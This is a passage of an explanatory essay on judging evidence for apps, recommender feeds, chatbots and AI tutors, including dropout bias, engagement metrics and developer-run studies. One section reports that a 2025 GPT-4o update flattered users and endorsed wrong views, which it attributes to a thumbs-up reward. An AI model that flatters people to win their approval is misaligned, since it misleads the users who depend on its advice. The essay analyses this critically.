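The missing data are a worry because the groups lost people at different rates. On average, 21.7 percent dropped out of the app groups and 11.8 percent out of the control groups. We can work out roughly how much this could matter. Suppose an app does nothing, changes in symptoms follow the same bell curve in both groups, and the people who leave are always those who did worst. Losing the bottom 21.7 percent raises the average of the rest by 0.37 SD, and losing the bottom 11.8 percent raises it by 0.22 SD. The useless app would then appear to have an effect of

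0.37 − 0.22 = 0.15 SD

That is half of the smallest effect in the review, but a small part of most of the others. Dropout could create a larger false effect if the two groups lost different kinds of people. If the worst cases left the app group while people who had recovered left the waiting list, the false effect would be about 0.6 SD. That seems unlikely as a general pattern, but dropout in a single trial can be much more uneven than the average. In one trial of a virtual reality app for panic disorder, 43 percent of the app group dropped out, compared with 8 percent of the controls.

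### Patients who rate themselves

Only one of the 23 studies had its staff measure the main outcome. They weighed participants and found that those using an obesity app had lost 2.9 kg more than the control group after three months. In almost all the other studies, the patients filled in a questionnaire and knew whether they had the app.

In a drug trial, patients usually take either the drug or an identical dummy pill, and nobody tells them which. This practice, called blinding, matters because people who expect to feel better often do, or at least say so. A patient who has spent three months on an app's exercises has reason to hope the effort was worth it. A patient in the control group knows she got nothing new, and in most of the German trials she was waiting for access to the same app. She may be disappointed, or may put off looking for other help. All of this widens the gap between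 the groups, even if the app's exercises are useless.

Asking the questions inside the app makes the answers less reliable, because the form can appear just after a relaxation exercise. An app that teaches people to see their worries as passing thoughts may also change how they interpret answer choices like "several days" or "nearly every day".

The questionnaires are still needed, because pain and low mood are experiences, and no blood test or scan can replace asking the person who has them. An interviewer who doesn't know which group a patient belongs to can remove some of the bias, but still depends on what the patient says. Sippli and colleagues call self-report a necessary choice for these apps, and question whether the standard grading tool should always treat it as a source of bias. They also doubt that a dummy app would work well as a control.

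Relying on self-reports is harder to justify when the outcome can be tested directly. In a German trial of an app for quitting smoking, 20.2 percent of the app group said they had stopped, compared with 10.5 percent of the controls. A breath or saliva test could have checked those answers. More than half of the app group also dropped out within three months, so the trial had both of the problems that the review found most often.

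### Therapy chatbots

AI therapy chatbots have all of these problems and have been tested in fewer trials. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Michael Heinz and colleagues, from the team that developed it, published the results in 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to the chatbot or to a waiting list. Participants rated their own symptoms after four and eight weeks.

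| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

A difference of 3.7 points is a good result, close to what PHTI found for self-guided programs. But people who were only waiting improved more than half as much as the chatbot group. An app maker with no control group would have reported the full 7.9 points. The study of the therapy chatbot Ash had no control group, so the 0.93 SD improvement among its users probably includes some change that would have happened without the chatbot.

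The waiting list also limits what patients can learn from the Therabot trial, which suggests only that the chatbot is better than nothing for about two months. A patient or health service choosing between a chatbot and a self-help book needs a trial that compares the two. Such a trial also makes expectations more equal, because both groups get something that might help.

Limbic, a British company that makes AI software for mental health care, ran a trial much closer to a fair comparison. Its researchers gave about 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either its AI therapy app or a digital workbook that taught similar techniques. Over six weeks, the app group used their program 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and for 3.8 times as long. Symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups, according to participants' own ratings.

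The researchers also reported that people who chose to use the app's more personalised features improved more. This is the same kind of comparison as the Illinois one between people who took part and people who didn't, so the randomised result is more reliable. That result gives no sign that the extra hours with the chatbot made people feel better than the workbook did.

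## Does engagement show that recommendations serve the people who get them?

Video and social media companies judge their recommendations mainly by engagement. By that standard, the chatbot would probably have won Limbic's trial. The extra hours people spent using it would have counted as the benefit, even though they didn't make people feel better.

### How a company trains and tests a feed

A recommender system picks a few items for each user out of thousands. For each candidate item, a statistical model estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it or watch it, based on what users did with earlier items. The system typically multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the items by their totals, highest first. In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two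 minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

In an invented example, a company gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. For an insulting post about a politician, the chances are 4 percent and 6 percent.

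holiday photo = 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20

insulting post = 0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 = 0.64

The insult goes to the top of the feed, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. The formula counts an angry reply the same as a grateful one.

When engineers change the model or the weights, they run an A/B test, giving the new version to a random share of users and comparing them with everyone else. This is a proper randomised trial, often with millions of people, but the outcome measured is usually engagement. The company is then judging the system by the same clicks and watch time it built the system to produce.

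Some of those clicks are mistakes. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who opens a promising video, watches for a while and realises it isn't what they wanted. Most systems log this as a success. In surveys of 6,644 and 3,864 people, nearly everyone had hesitated over recommendations, and many had carried on with something they no longer wanted, which left them frustrated.

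### A user with two selves

A company might make this mistake even if it cared only about its users' happiness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show why by modelling a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self. They compare the company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest who emptied it was hoping someone would take it away.

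In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and with probability p it makes the user go straight on to the next one, even if the reflective self would rather stop. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, and we set the value of that time at 1.

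On each visit, the user therefore sees an average of 1 ÷ (1 − q) items while she still wants them, and then an average of p ÷ (1 − p) more because she hasn't managed to stop. She gains v − 1 from each item in the first group and loses 1 on each item in the second.

items per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − 1) ÷ (1 − q) − p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5. The user sees five items she wants and one she doesn't, for a net value of 4. The company tries two new versions of the feed. One has content that holds her real interest for longer, which raises q to 0.875. The other has content that is harder to stop watching, which raises p to 0.8.

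| Version | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 |
| Holds her interest longer | 9 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 9 | 1 |

Both versions raise engagement by half. They would score equally well in an A/B test on session length, although one nearly doubles what the user gets from a visit and the other cuts it by three-quarters.

As the company raises p, visits get longer until they reach ten items, when p is about 0.83. At that point the five unwanted items cancel out the five wanted ones, and the net value to the user is zero. If p goes any higher, the user's reflective self decides that the app isn't worth opening, and engagement falls to zero. The company would have seen its engagement figures improve until the user deleted her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever p is the only thing the company can change, engagement peaks exactly where the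 user gains nothing.

Content that appeals to impulse may also be worth more to the reflective self, so the appeal isn't always bad. Suppose v is 2 + 0.8p instead of a fixed 2, and q stays at 0.8. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the net value rises from 5 to 6. By the time p reaches 0.8, the net value has fallen to 4.2, although visits have grown from the original five items to nine. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net value only up to a point, and the company can't locate that point from session length.

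The model shows that more time on a platform can mean either more value or less, but not which is more common. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. That seems right for someone who is still scrolling at 2 a.m. and wishes she were asleep, but less obviously right for someone who says he ought to watch documentaries and enjoys watching football.

### Why engagement undercounts niche tastes

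Even when users have no inner conflict, engagement can miss most of what they gain, because a click counts the same whether the user found the item passable or loved it. For this reason, Besbes and colleagues found, a tiny gain in engagement can come with a large loss for users.

In one round of their model, a popular item is worth 1 to every user, and choosing nothing is worth 0. A niche item is worth 19 to one user in 20 and −1 to the rest. Each user's taste also varies a little at random from item to item. If the platform shows two popular items, users choose one of them 84 percent of the time. If it replaces one of these with a niche item, the users who like it almost always choose something, but the others choose something only 76 percent of the time. Overall engagement falls to 77 percent, while the average value to users rises by 23 percent.

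The fans gain a great deal, but their engagement can rise only from 84 to 100 percent. The company's test would show engagement falling by 7 or 8 percentage points, and the company would very likely remove the niche items.

In the paper's main example, the loss of engagement is only 0.12 percent because the platform is very patient and soon learns who isn't a fan. The loss is 1.2 percent for a fairly patient platform and 10.6 percent for one that considers only the current visit. A short A/B test would mostly measure this early loss.

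### Asking people about their own tweets

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking by asking users what they thought of the results. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that each person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. Twitter had no such data on these tweets, so the researchers had to collect these answers themselves.

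On average, people rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher than the newest tweets, by 0.06 SD. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 SD lower than the newest political tweets, and those it chose also expressed much more anger. Across all topics, the algorithm's tweets showed 0.24 SD more hostility to the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side.

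Twitter's own A/B tests found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. But users' own ratings favored the algorithm only slightly overall, and on politics they favored the feed without it. This doesn't mean that people disliked the algorithm. They reported feeling a little happier after reading its tweets, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The study covers ten tweets per feed at one moment, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They judged the tweets one by one in a survey, which encourages more thought than scrolling does. That helps show what people want on reflection, but people don't usually read Twitter that way.

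The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell a lot and readers didn't see more of their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets to choose from, so it is hard to know what a platform with millions could do.

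### Letting people build the feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave young Americans one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then showed participants eight similar posts and asked them to divide ten coins among the posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but they hadn't engaged more with reliable sources in the first feed.

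In interviews, 20 participants then chose and ordered posts from a set of 15, guided by values such as accuracy and diversity. They found their feeds more satisfying than one that ranked the same posts by total engagement. Their feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random orderings did, and were about as politically mixed.

This study is much weaker evidence than the Twitter audit. The researchers kept only people who had shown a gap between what they said and what they did, because they wanted to study how people explain it. Participants were also curating for an invented character, such as a 24-year-old liberal activist, so they may have picked what they thought somebody else ought to read. The feed they compared with their own wasn't personalised to anyone, so it was easy to improve on. The study is better evidence of how people weigh accuracy against entertainment than of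 what would make them happy after a month.

### Changing the feed without the platform's help

Surveys about single posts can't show how using a different feed over time affects people. Finding that out requires an experiment that changes the feed for a randomly chosen group. Academics who did this on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 worked with Meta, but researchers have since found several ways to do it on their own.

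The simplest approach is to use a setting that already exists. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 finished the study, and about 85 percent said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed.

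Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders write their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues built three feeds and assigned 2,000 users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One imitated the engagement ranking of the big platforms, one was chronological, and one showed fewer toxic posts and fewer posts from people who post constantly.

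Researchers can use a browser extension to reorder a feed even on a platform that offers no choice of feed. The extension intercepts the posts, sends them to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used one on X with 1,256 people for ten days, the first three without any changes. A language model flagged posts that expressed antidemocratic views or hostility between parties. The extension then moved those posts down for some users and added more of them for others. It also put short survey questions in the feed, so people reported their feelings while scrolling. Afterwards, 74 percent said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers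 they thought the researchers wanted.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale, testing five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable sources. Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund two of the five, which used its software to score posts.

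| Study | Change to the feed | Engagement | What users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm instead of chronological order | +0.14 SD | No significant change in well-being |
| Northwestern University | Less toxic feed instead of engagement ranking | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment after the election |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down | No significant change in time, likes or reposts | Less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not afterwards |
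| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, averaged | X +0.32, Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20 minutes a day | Slightly worse experience (−0.038 SD), no change in well-being |

The X figure in the top row is for people who were using the chronological feed when the study began. They had opted out of the default algorithmic feed, and they used X more once the researchers switched them back to it. Their well-being didn't measurably change. However, the group had only about 1,200 people, and a feed is a small part of anyone's life, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The algorithm also shifted their views on current political issues 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, which engagement figures don't measure.

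The six-month experiment doesn't fit well with the view that engagement measures users' experience, or with the view that the two are opposed. An engineer who looked only at active time would have adopted the new rankings at X and rejected them at Facebook. Users reported a slightly worse experience overall, and most of that decline came from the ranking that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. But the survey didn't separate the three platforms, so we can't say that people on X spent more time there and liked it less.

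The rankings also reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 SD. The news ranking reduced hostility more than average but did worse than average on user experience. A feed can therefore be better for society and less pleasant for the person reading it, so an evaluator has to decide which of these to test. Most of the extension experiments were designed to measure political hostility, so they provide less evidence about whether the feeds served their users.

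On X, moving hostile posts down in the feed lowered anger by about 5 points on a 100-point scale but had no detectable effect on how long people stayed or how much they liked and shared. A company that relied on its logs would not have known that its users were less angry. Participants in the Bluesky study had to log in twice a day, so it can't show whether the more enjoyable feed would have brought people back more often.

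The extensions didn't reach phones, where most people use social media, and studies using them can't show how writers and politicians would behave if everybody's feed changed. Of the 17,095 people who installed the six-month extension, 9,386 stayed long enough and answered enough questions to be included in the analysis, and the last survey drew only 3,739 responses. Dropout matters most for the comparison if it differs between the groups, and the researchers found no sign that it did.

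### Paying people to leave

Researchers can also learn what a platform does for people by taking it away. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users about $100 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with family and friends or watching television alone. On a survey of happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, the group that deactivated scored 0.09 standard deviations better than the control group. They also knew less about the news, and they kept using Facebook less after the payments ended.

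Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which researchers persuaded people to give up social media. They report that these people don't appear less happy, and that some appear happier. If spending an hour a day on Facebook were a good measure of how much people benefit from it, we would expect them to be less happy without it.

Participants still thought Facebook was worth something to them, since they typically wanted about $100 before they would give it up for a month. They also knew that they had left, and some may have expected to feel better. And an experiment that removes the whole platform can't separate the effects of recommendations from those of messages, groups and photos of relatives. It tests whether people are better off with Facebook as it is, not whether a better feed would help them.

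### The case for trusting what people choose

A platform could reasonably reply that it has no reason to trust what people say in a survey over what they do every evening. It is easy to say that you want more science and less gossip, and saying so makes a good impression, but the same person may be tired after work and get real pleasure from the gossip. Surveys can also reproduce people's prejudices, as the feed built from users' own ratings did when it dropped tweets from the other political side. And the Twitter audit found that people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement was at least a rough guide to what they wanted.

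Platforms don't rely on clicks alone. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos, and many companies track retention, the share of users who come back the next day or month. Retention is harder than clicks to inflate with a misleading thumbnail, because people who feel cheated may not return. Zou and colleagues, one of whom works for Alibaba, reported a test on a video platform with millions of users, where engineers stopped treating unwanted clicks as signs of interest. Next-day retention rose by up to 0.67 percent. That is a large gain for a mature platform, and the company and its users probably both benefited.

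But people also come back out of habit, or because their friends are there. In the model with two selves, a user returns as long as a visit is worth anything to her. She returns as reliably to the version worth 1 as to the version worth 7, so retention would reveal a problem only when she was about to leave, and a test lasting a few weeks might end before then. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months and publish the combined results. This would catch slow losses that a short test misses, provided the company measures something besides engagement at the end.

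Retention and surveys are better measures than clicks. A change that raises watch time, retention and users' ratings together is more likely to be good for users than one that raises watch time alone. But the company can also train its system on retention and survey ratings, and then they can develop the same problem.

### When users approve of the wrong answers

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

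In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had happened. Developers train a chatbot partly by rewarding it for good answers, and this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It didn't determine how much each change contributed.

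Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

An invented example shows how approval can reward flattery. A hundred people ask a chatbot about their business plans, of which 30 are sound. An honest chatbot praises those 30 and criticises the other 70. If 90 percent of the people it praises press thumbs-up, and 50 percent of the people it criticises do, its approval rate is

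(30 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 62 percent

A chatbot that praises every plan gets 90 percent approval, and it is wrong about 70 of the 100 plans.

A thumbs-up is a stated preference, so replacing clicks with ratings wouldn't have prevented this. How far we can trust a user's approval depends on what the user can judge. Viewers know best whether a comedy was funny, but someone who asks a chatbot about a business plan, a medicine or a quarrel with a sister often can't tell whether the advice was good, and may not find out for months. An evaluator can test for sycophancy without asking users, by giving the chatbot a series of false claims and counting how often it agrees. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

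## What changes when the builder runs the evaluation?

OpenAI wrote the tests that its flattering update passed, and it decided what the results meant. This is normal, because the maker of a product has the users, the data and a reason to pay for research. Buyers therefore often have only builder-run evaluations, which are studies that the maker carried out, commissioned or co-authored. Education has some of the best evidence on how much this matters. The US Department of Education has kept an archive of selected studies, the What Works Clearinghouse, since 2002, and both developers and outsiders have tested some of the programs in it.

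### The developer effect

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies of the same program in that archive. Studies the developer had conducted or funded reported effects 1.7 times as large, on average, as independent studies did. If independent studies found that a reading program raised scores by 0.10 SD, one would expect its developer to report about 0.17 SD.

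The Hechinger Report described the sample in 2019, when the paper was still a draft. It included about 170 studies of reading and maths programs, going back to 1984, all comparing students who got a program with students who didn't. Independent researchers carried out 96 of them, and 73 studies had some connection to the developer. Wolf counted a study as the developer's even if the company had hired outsiders to do it. She often had to contact the researchers to find out who had paid.

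The researchers controlled for other differences that might explain the developers' larger gains, such as testing more of the programs that produce larger gains, like one-to-one tutoring, or testing on younger children, who tend to improve more. They also had both kinds of study for 18 programs, and in the draft paper the developers' gains for those programs were 80 percent higher. The final paper's figure of 70 percent is close to that, but it can't be very precise if it also rests on a few dozen programs at most.

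Some of the gap may be real. A developer that runs its own trial can send staff to train teachers and fix problems, and students may learn more as a result. A school that later buys the program without that support should still expect the smaller effect.

### How results grow without fraud

Wolf told The Hechinger Report that there were probably some cases of fraud, but not "across the board". The simplest explanation is that companies don't publish their failures. A government or foundation that pays for a study expects a report even if the results are disappointing, but a developer can call a failed trial a pilot and leave it unpublished.

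An invented example shows how much this can do. Suppose a program's true effect is 0.10 SD, and chance typically moves the result of a trial up or down by about as much again (a standard error of 0.10 SD). The company runs many honest trials and publishes only those that come out above 0.10. If the results follow a bell curve, the published trials will average

0.10 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.18 SD

That is 1.8 times the true effect, although every published figure is correct. Discarding the worse half of the trials would be enough to produce the whole developer effect.

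Developers can also leave out some of the students. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, recalled a study that dropped struggling readers from the program group if they didn't finish, but kept the control group's struggling readers and their low scores. Wolf found a developer study that had removed students from the program group after they had been randomly assigned to it. People who do this may sincerely believe that a student who never finished a program can't show what it does.

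The choice of comparison group also matters. Most of the German health apps were compared only with people on a waiting list, and reviewers rated the apps' trials as having a high risk of bias. Even when someone else runs the study, the maker can choose which figures to lead with, as Khan did with the Khanmigo trial.

Wolf asked researchers who had heard her present the results whether they were surprised. "Every single person said 'no,'" she told The Hechinger Report.

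### Who wrote the test?

Developers often write their own tests as well, and a test that closely follows the lessons can also inflate results. This can happen regardless of who runs the study, since a university team with no connection to a company may write such a test too.

Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) used the same archive but sorted the tests instead of the studies. They called a test non-independent if its developers might have had a stake in the program. After controlling for study quality and program characteristics, they found larger average effects on non-independent tests.

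The most useful comparisons come from studies that used both independent and non-independent tests, because the students, teachers and evaluator are the same and only the test differs. There were 67 such studies, and 50 of them used both kinds of test in the same subject area. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) reports that, within the same study, effects were 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations larger on non-independent tests. That difference is three to four times the effect of Khan Academy in the better year of the Tennessee trial.

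Wolf and Harbatkin also concluded that the two kinds of test measure mostly different things. A large gain on the maker's test is therefore weak evidence that students will do better on the school's. Adding this gap to the developer effect would probably count some of the same difference twice, because developers often use their own tests.

### What an outside test can miss

A developer could reply that the outside test is at fault. Suppose a program teaches only fractions and raises the share of fraction questions that students get right from 50 to 70 percent. The developer's test has 20 questions, all on fractions, and its scores have a standard deviation of 5 questions. The state exam has 40 questions, 4 of them on fractions, and its scores have a standard deviation of 8 questions.

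effect on the developer's test = 0.20 × 20 ÷ 5 = 0.8 SD

effect on the state exam = 0.20 × 4 ÷ 8 = 0.1 SD

Both results are correct, and nobody has cheated. A school deciding whether to buy the program should go by the 0.8 if it wants better fractions and by the 0.1 if it wants better exam results.

Gilbert and Soland tried to find out how much of the gap comes from this kind of matching. Their paper, first released in 2024, uses students' answers to individual questions from 32 randomised trials of educational programs. The researchers running the trials had written the tests for 35 of the 54 outcomes. Effects averaged 0.10 SD on independent tests and were 0.14 SD larger on the researchers' own tests.

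If researchers write questions to match their lessons but can't fully predict which ones will match best, scores should improve much more on some questions than on others. The effects did vary more from question to question on the researchers' tests, and tests with more variation showed larger effects overall. But adjusting for this variation reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD, leaving about 85 percent of it unexplained.

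On one first-grade vocabulary test, the average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect on the word "settle" was over 3 SD, although the program reportedly hadn't taught that word directly. In another trial that Gilbert and Soland mention, leaving out a single question reduced the estimated effect by 40 percent. A developer with a short test could get a large effect by chance from one question without noticing.

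Few of the paper's trials used both kinds of test, so it mostly compares different programs. When Gilbert and Soland also controlled for the subject of the test, the gap fell to 0.08 SD, with a standard error of 0.05. The matching explanation may therefore account for more or less than 15 percent of the gap, and this sample is too small to tell which.

A disappointing result on a closely matched test, such as NUMI's for the mastery rule, is harder to explain away.

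### What sellers tell public buyers

Many buyers never compare studies. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments with more than 600 member organisations, asks companies that sell AI systems to complete a fact sheet with 23 open questions, including how the company measures performance and how well the system currently performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 sellers and public officials.

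In 21 of the 39 sheets, the company gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. Other companies gave a number but not the data behind it, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a city could not test a rival product on the same questions.

A score like 90 percent means little unless you know what questions were on the test. Suppose a company builds a chatbot for a city, and the chatbot answers 98 percent of easy questions correctly and 58 percent of hard ones. It will score 90 percent on a test with four easy questions for every hard one, and 66 percent if the proportions are reversed. If the company chooses the test but only the city knows what its residents will ask, the chatbot's accuracy in use could differ from its test score.

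When asked about performance, one company cited a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time it takes to write a report. A busy department would find that useful, but it would also need to know how many of the reports contain mistakes.

The companies had understandable reasons for saying little. The coalition puts completed sheets in a searchable public registry, so they serve as advertisements as well as disclosures, and competitors can read them. Sellers also worried about legal risk. The coalition mainly checks that a sheet is complete, not that the answers are accurate or informative, so a missing number is not evidence of a bad product. One seller thought openness helped with state and local governments, and Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that officials treat the sheets as a starting point for further questions. The researchers volunteered with the coalition while they studied it, which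 makes their criticism of its form more credible.

### A university that reported harm from its own assistant

The University of Maryland had built its own AI study assistant, so it had reason to want a good result. Axel Persaud, the official who oversaw the pilot, said in the university's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* that anecdotal reports had been "pretty good". The provost, Jennifer King Rice, had asked for a proper study before the launch. Persaud and Rice both became co-authors of Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), the trial that found grades were 0.37 SD lower in classes with the assistant.

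A result that embarrasses the builder is easy to believe, but it can still be wrong. Bartanen, an education professor who uses AI in his own teaching, pointed out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened the assistant. About 40 percent of those used it in just one session. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, their grades must have fallen by

0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

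That would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent. The same calculation for participation on the course website gives a fall of 6 standard deviations, which isn't credible. Bartanen considers the large effects implausible on their face.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it. Instructors may have answered fewer questions or changed their assignments, and students may have taken the assistant's arrival as permission to use ChatGPT for everything. Liu and colleagues say that readers must consider the wider AI environment. But with only 30 instructors in the trial, chance could explain much of the difference.

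The 0.37 applies to sections of the same course. The abstract of another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, also gives an estimate across all courses of 0.29 SD, which was statistically significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally use. The October working paper's abstract leaves out the 0.29. Academics have their own reasons to lead with a striking figure, even when it makes their employer's product look bad.

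The trial also provides little evidence about AI tutoring, because the assistant mostly wasn't set up to tutor. It gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 11 percent were for practice or test preparation.

Rice told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the university had no "clear findings" and would hold off on a wider launch. Bartanen, who was not involved in the study, trusts the result even less than Rice does, which is some reason to doubt that Rice was playing down a bad result. Postponing the launch also seems a sensible response to a possible harm that nobody can yet explain.

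### Google's trial in Sierra Leone

Google took more precautions against favouring its own product. In autumn 2025 it tested Guided Learning, a Gemini chatbot feature that asks students questions and leads them through a problem step by step. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports results from 48 maths classes in 12 junior secondary schools, with 1,763 students aged 13 or over. Google DeepMind led the collaboration, while the evaluation was led by Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the children who are learning least.

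The researchers randomly chose half of the classes in each school and grade to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. They registered the plan and the analysis beforehand. They hired a consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and give the tests, and to score them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered that term's topics, and the rest covered broader maths, including material from earlier grades.

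Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 SD more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95 percent confidence interval for this intention-to-treat effect runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the effect could plausibly be tiny or very large. About 8 percent of the students who took the first test missed the second, far fewer than in most of the German app trials.

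There is no good reason to apply the full discount for the developer effect to Google's result of 0.258 SD. The factor of 1.7 is an average over studies with many different weaknesses, and Google's trial, which had a registered plan and an outside test, avoided several of them. Dividing by 1.7 would give 0.15 SD, which is still well within the confidence interval.

The comparison makes it hard to tell what Gemini itself contributed. The Gemini classes also had tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a four-part lesson plan, while the other classes had ordinary lessons. Each school had a monitor who charged the devices and helped with technical problems. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so a difference in training can't explain the results. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that they tested a whole approach to lessons, and a school that bought only the chatbot might gain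 much less.

The effect also varied widely between students around the average. It rose by 0.195 SD for each SD of starting maths skill. If this relationship is linear, a student who started one SD above average skill would gain about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below would gain about 0.06 SD. Google called this the opposite of its ambition and, to its credit, reported the finding in the main results.

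The report's most quotable claim is that the gain equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. This conversion is based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, and implies that students there gain about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a normal year. The same gain of 0.258 SD would equal fewer years in a country where students normally learn faster.

The AEA RCT Registry lists no public data, no data available on request and no analysis files for the trial. Outsiders can check what Google promised to measure, but they can't repeat the calculations without the data. Google says this is the first report from a series of trials in several countries. If it registers the others in the same way, readers can see whether any results are missing.

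### Four questions about any study

Maryland and Google were both testing their own products, but their studies have quite different weaknesses, so readers also need to know who holds the data, who picks the outcome measure, who pays, and who can stop publication. The party with the data decides what anyone else can check. Whoever picks the outcome measure can choose one that favours the product, especially after seeing the results, and a funder who dislikes the results may not pay for another study. The power to stop publication probably matters most, because nobody can correct for a study they have never heard of.

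Meta's research on the 2020 US election does well on two of the four. Facebook (2020), as Meta was then called, announced that its researchers would work with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose its 15 other members. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the company did not pay them and they did not answer to it. Meta also said it had no authority to restrict the findings, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

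Meta's employees ran the analyses on the raw user data, as CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* explains, so the academics depended on them for every result. The company was also closely involved in shaping the questions and methods.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, was the project's appointed independent observer throughout. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called the studies rigorous and the work trustworthy, but he did not think the project should be a model for others because "it was independence by permission from Meta". If a company refuses permission, the public learns nothing.

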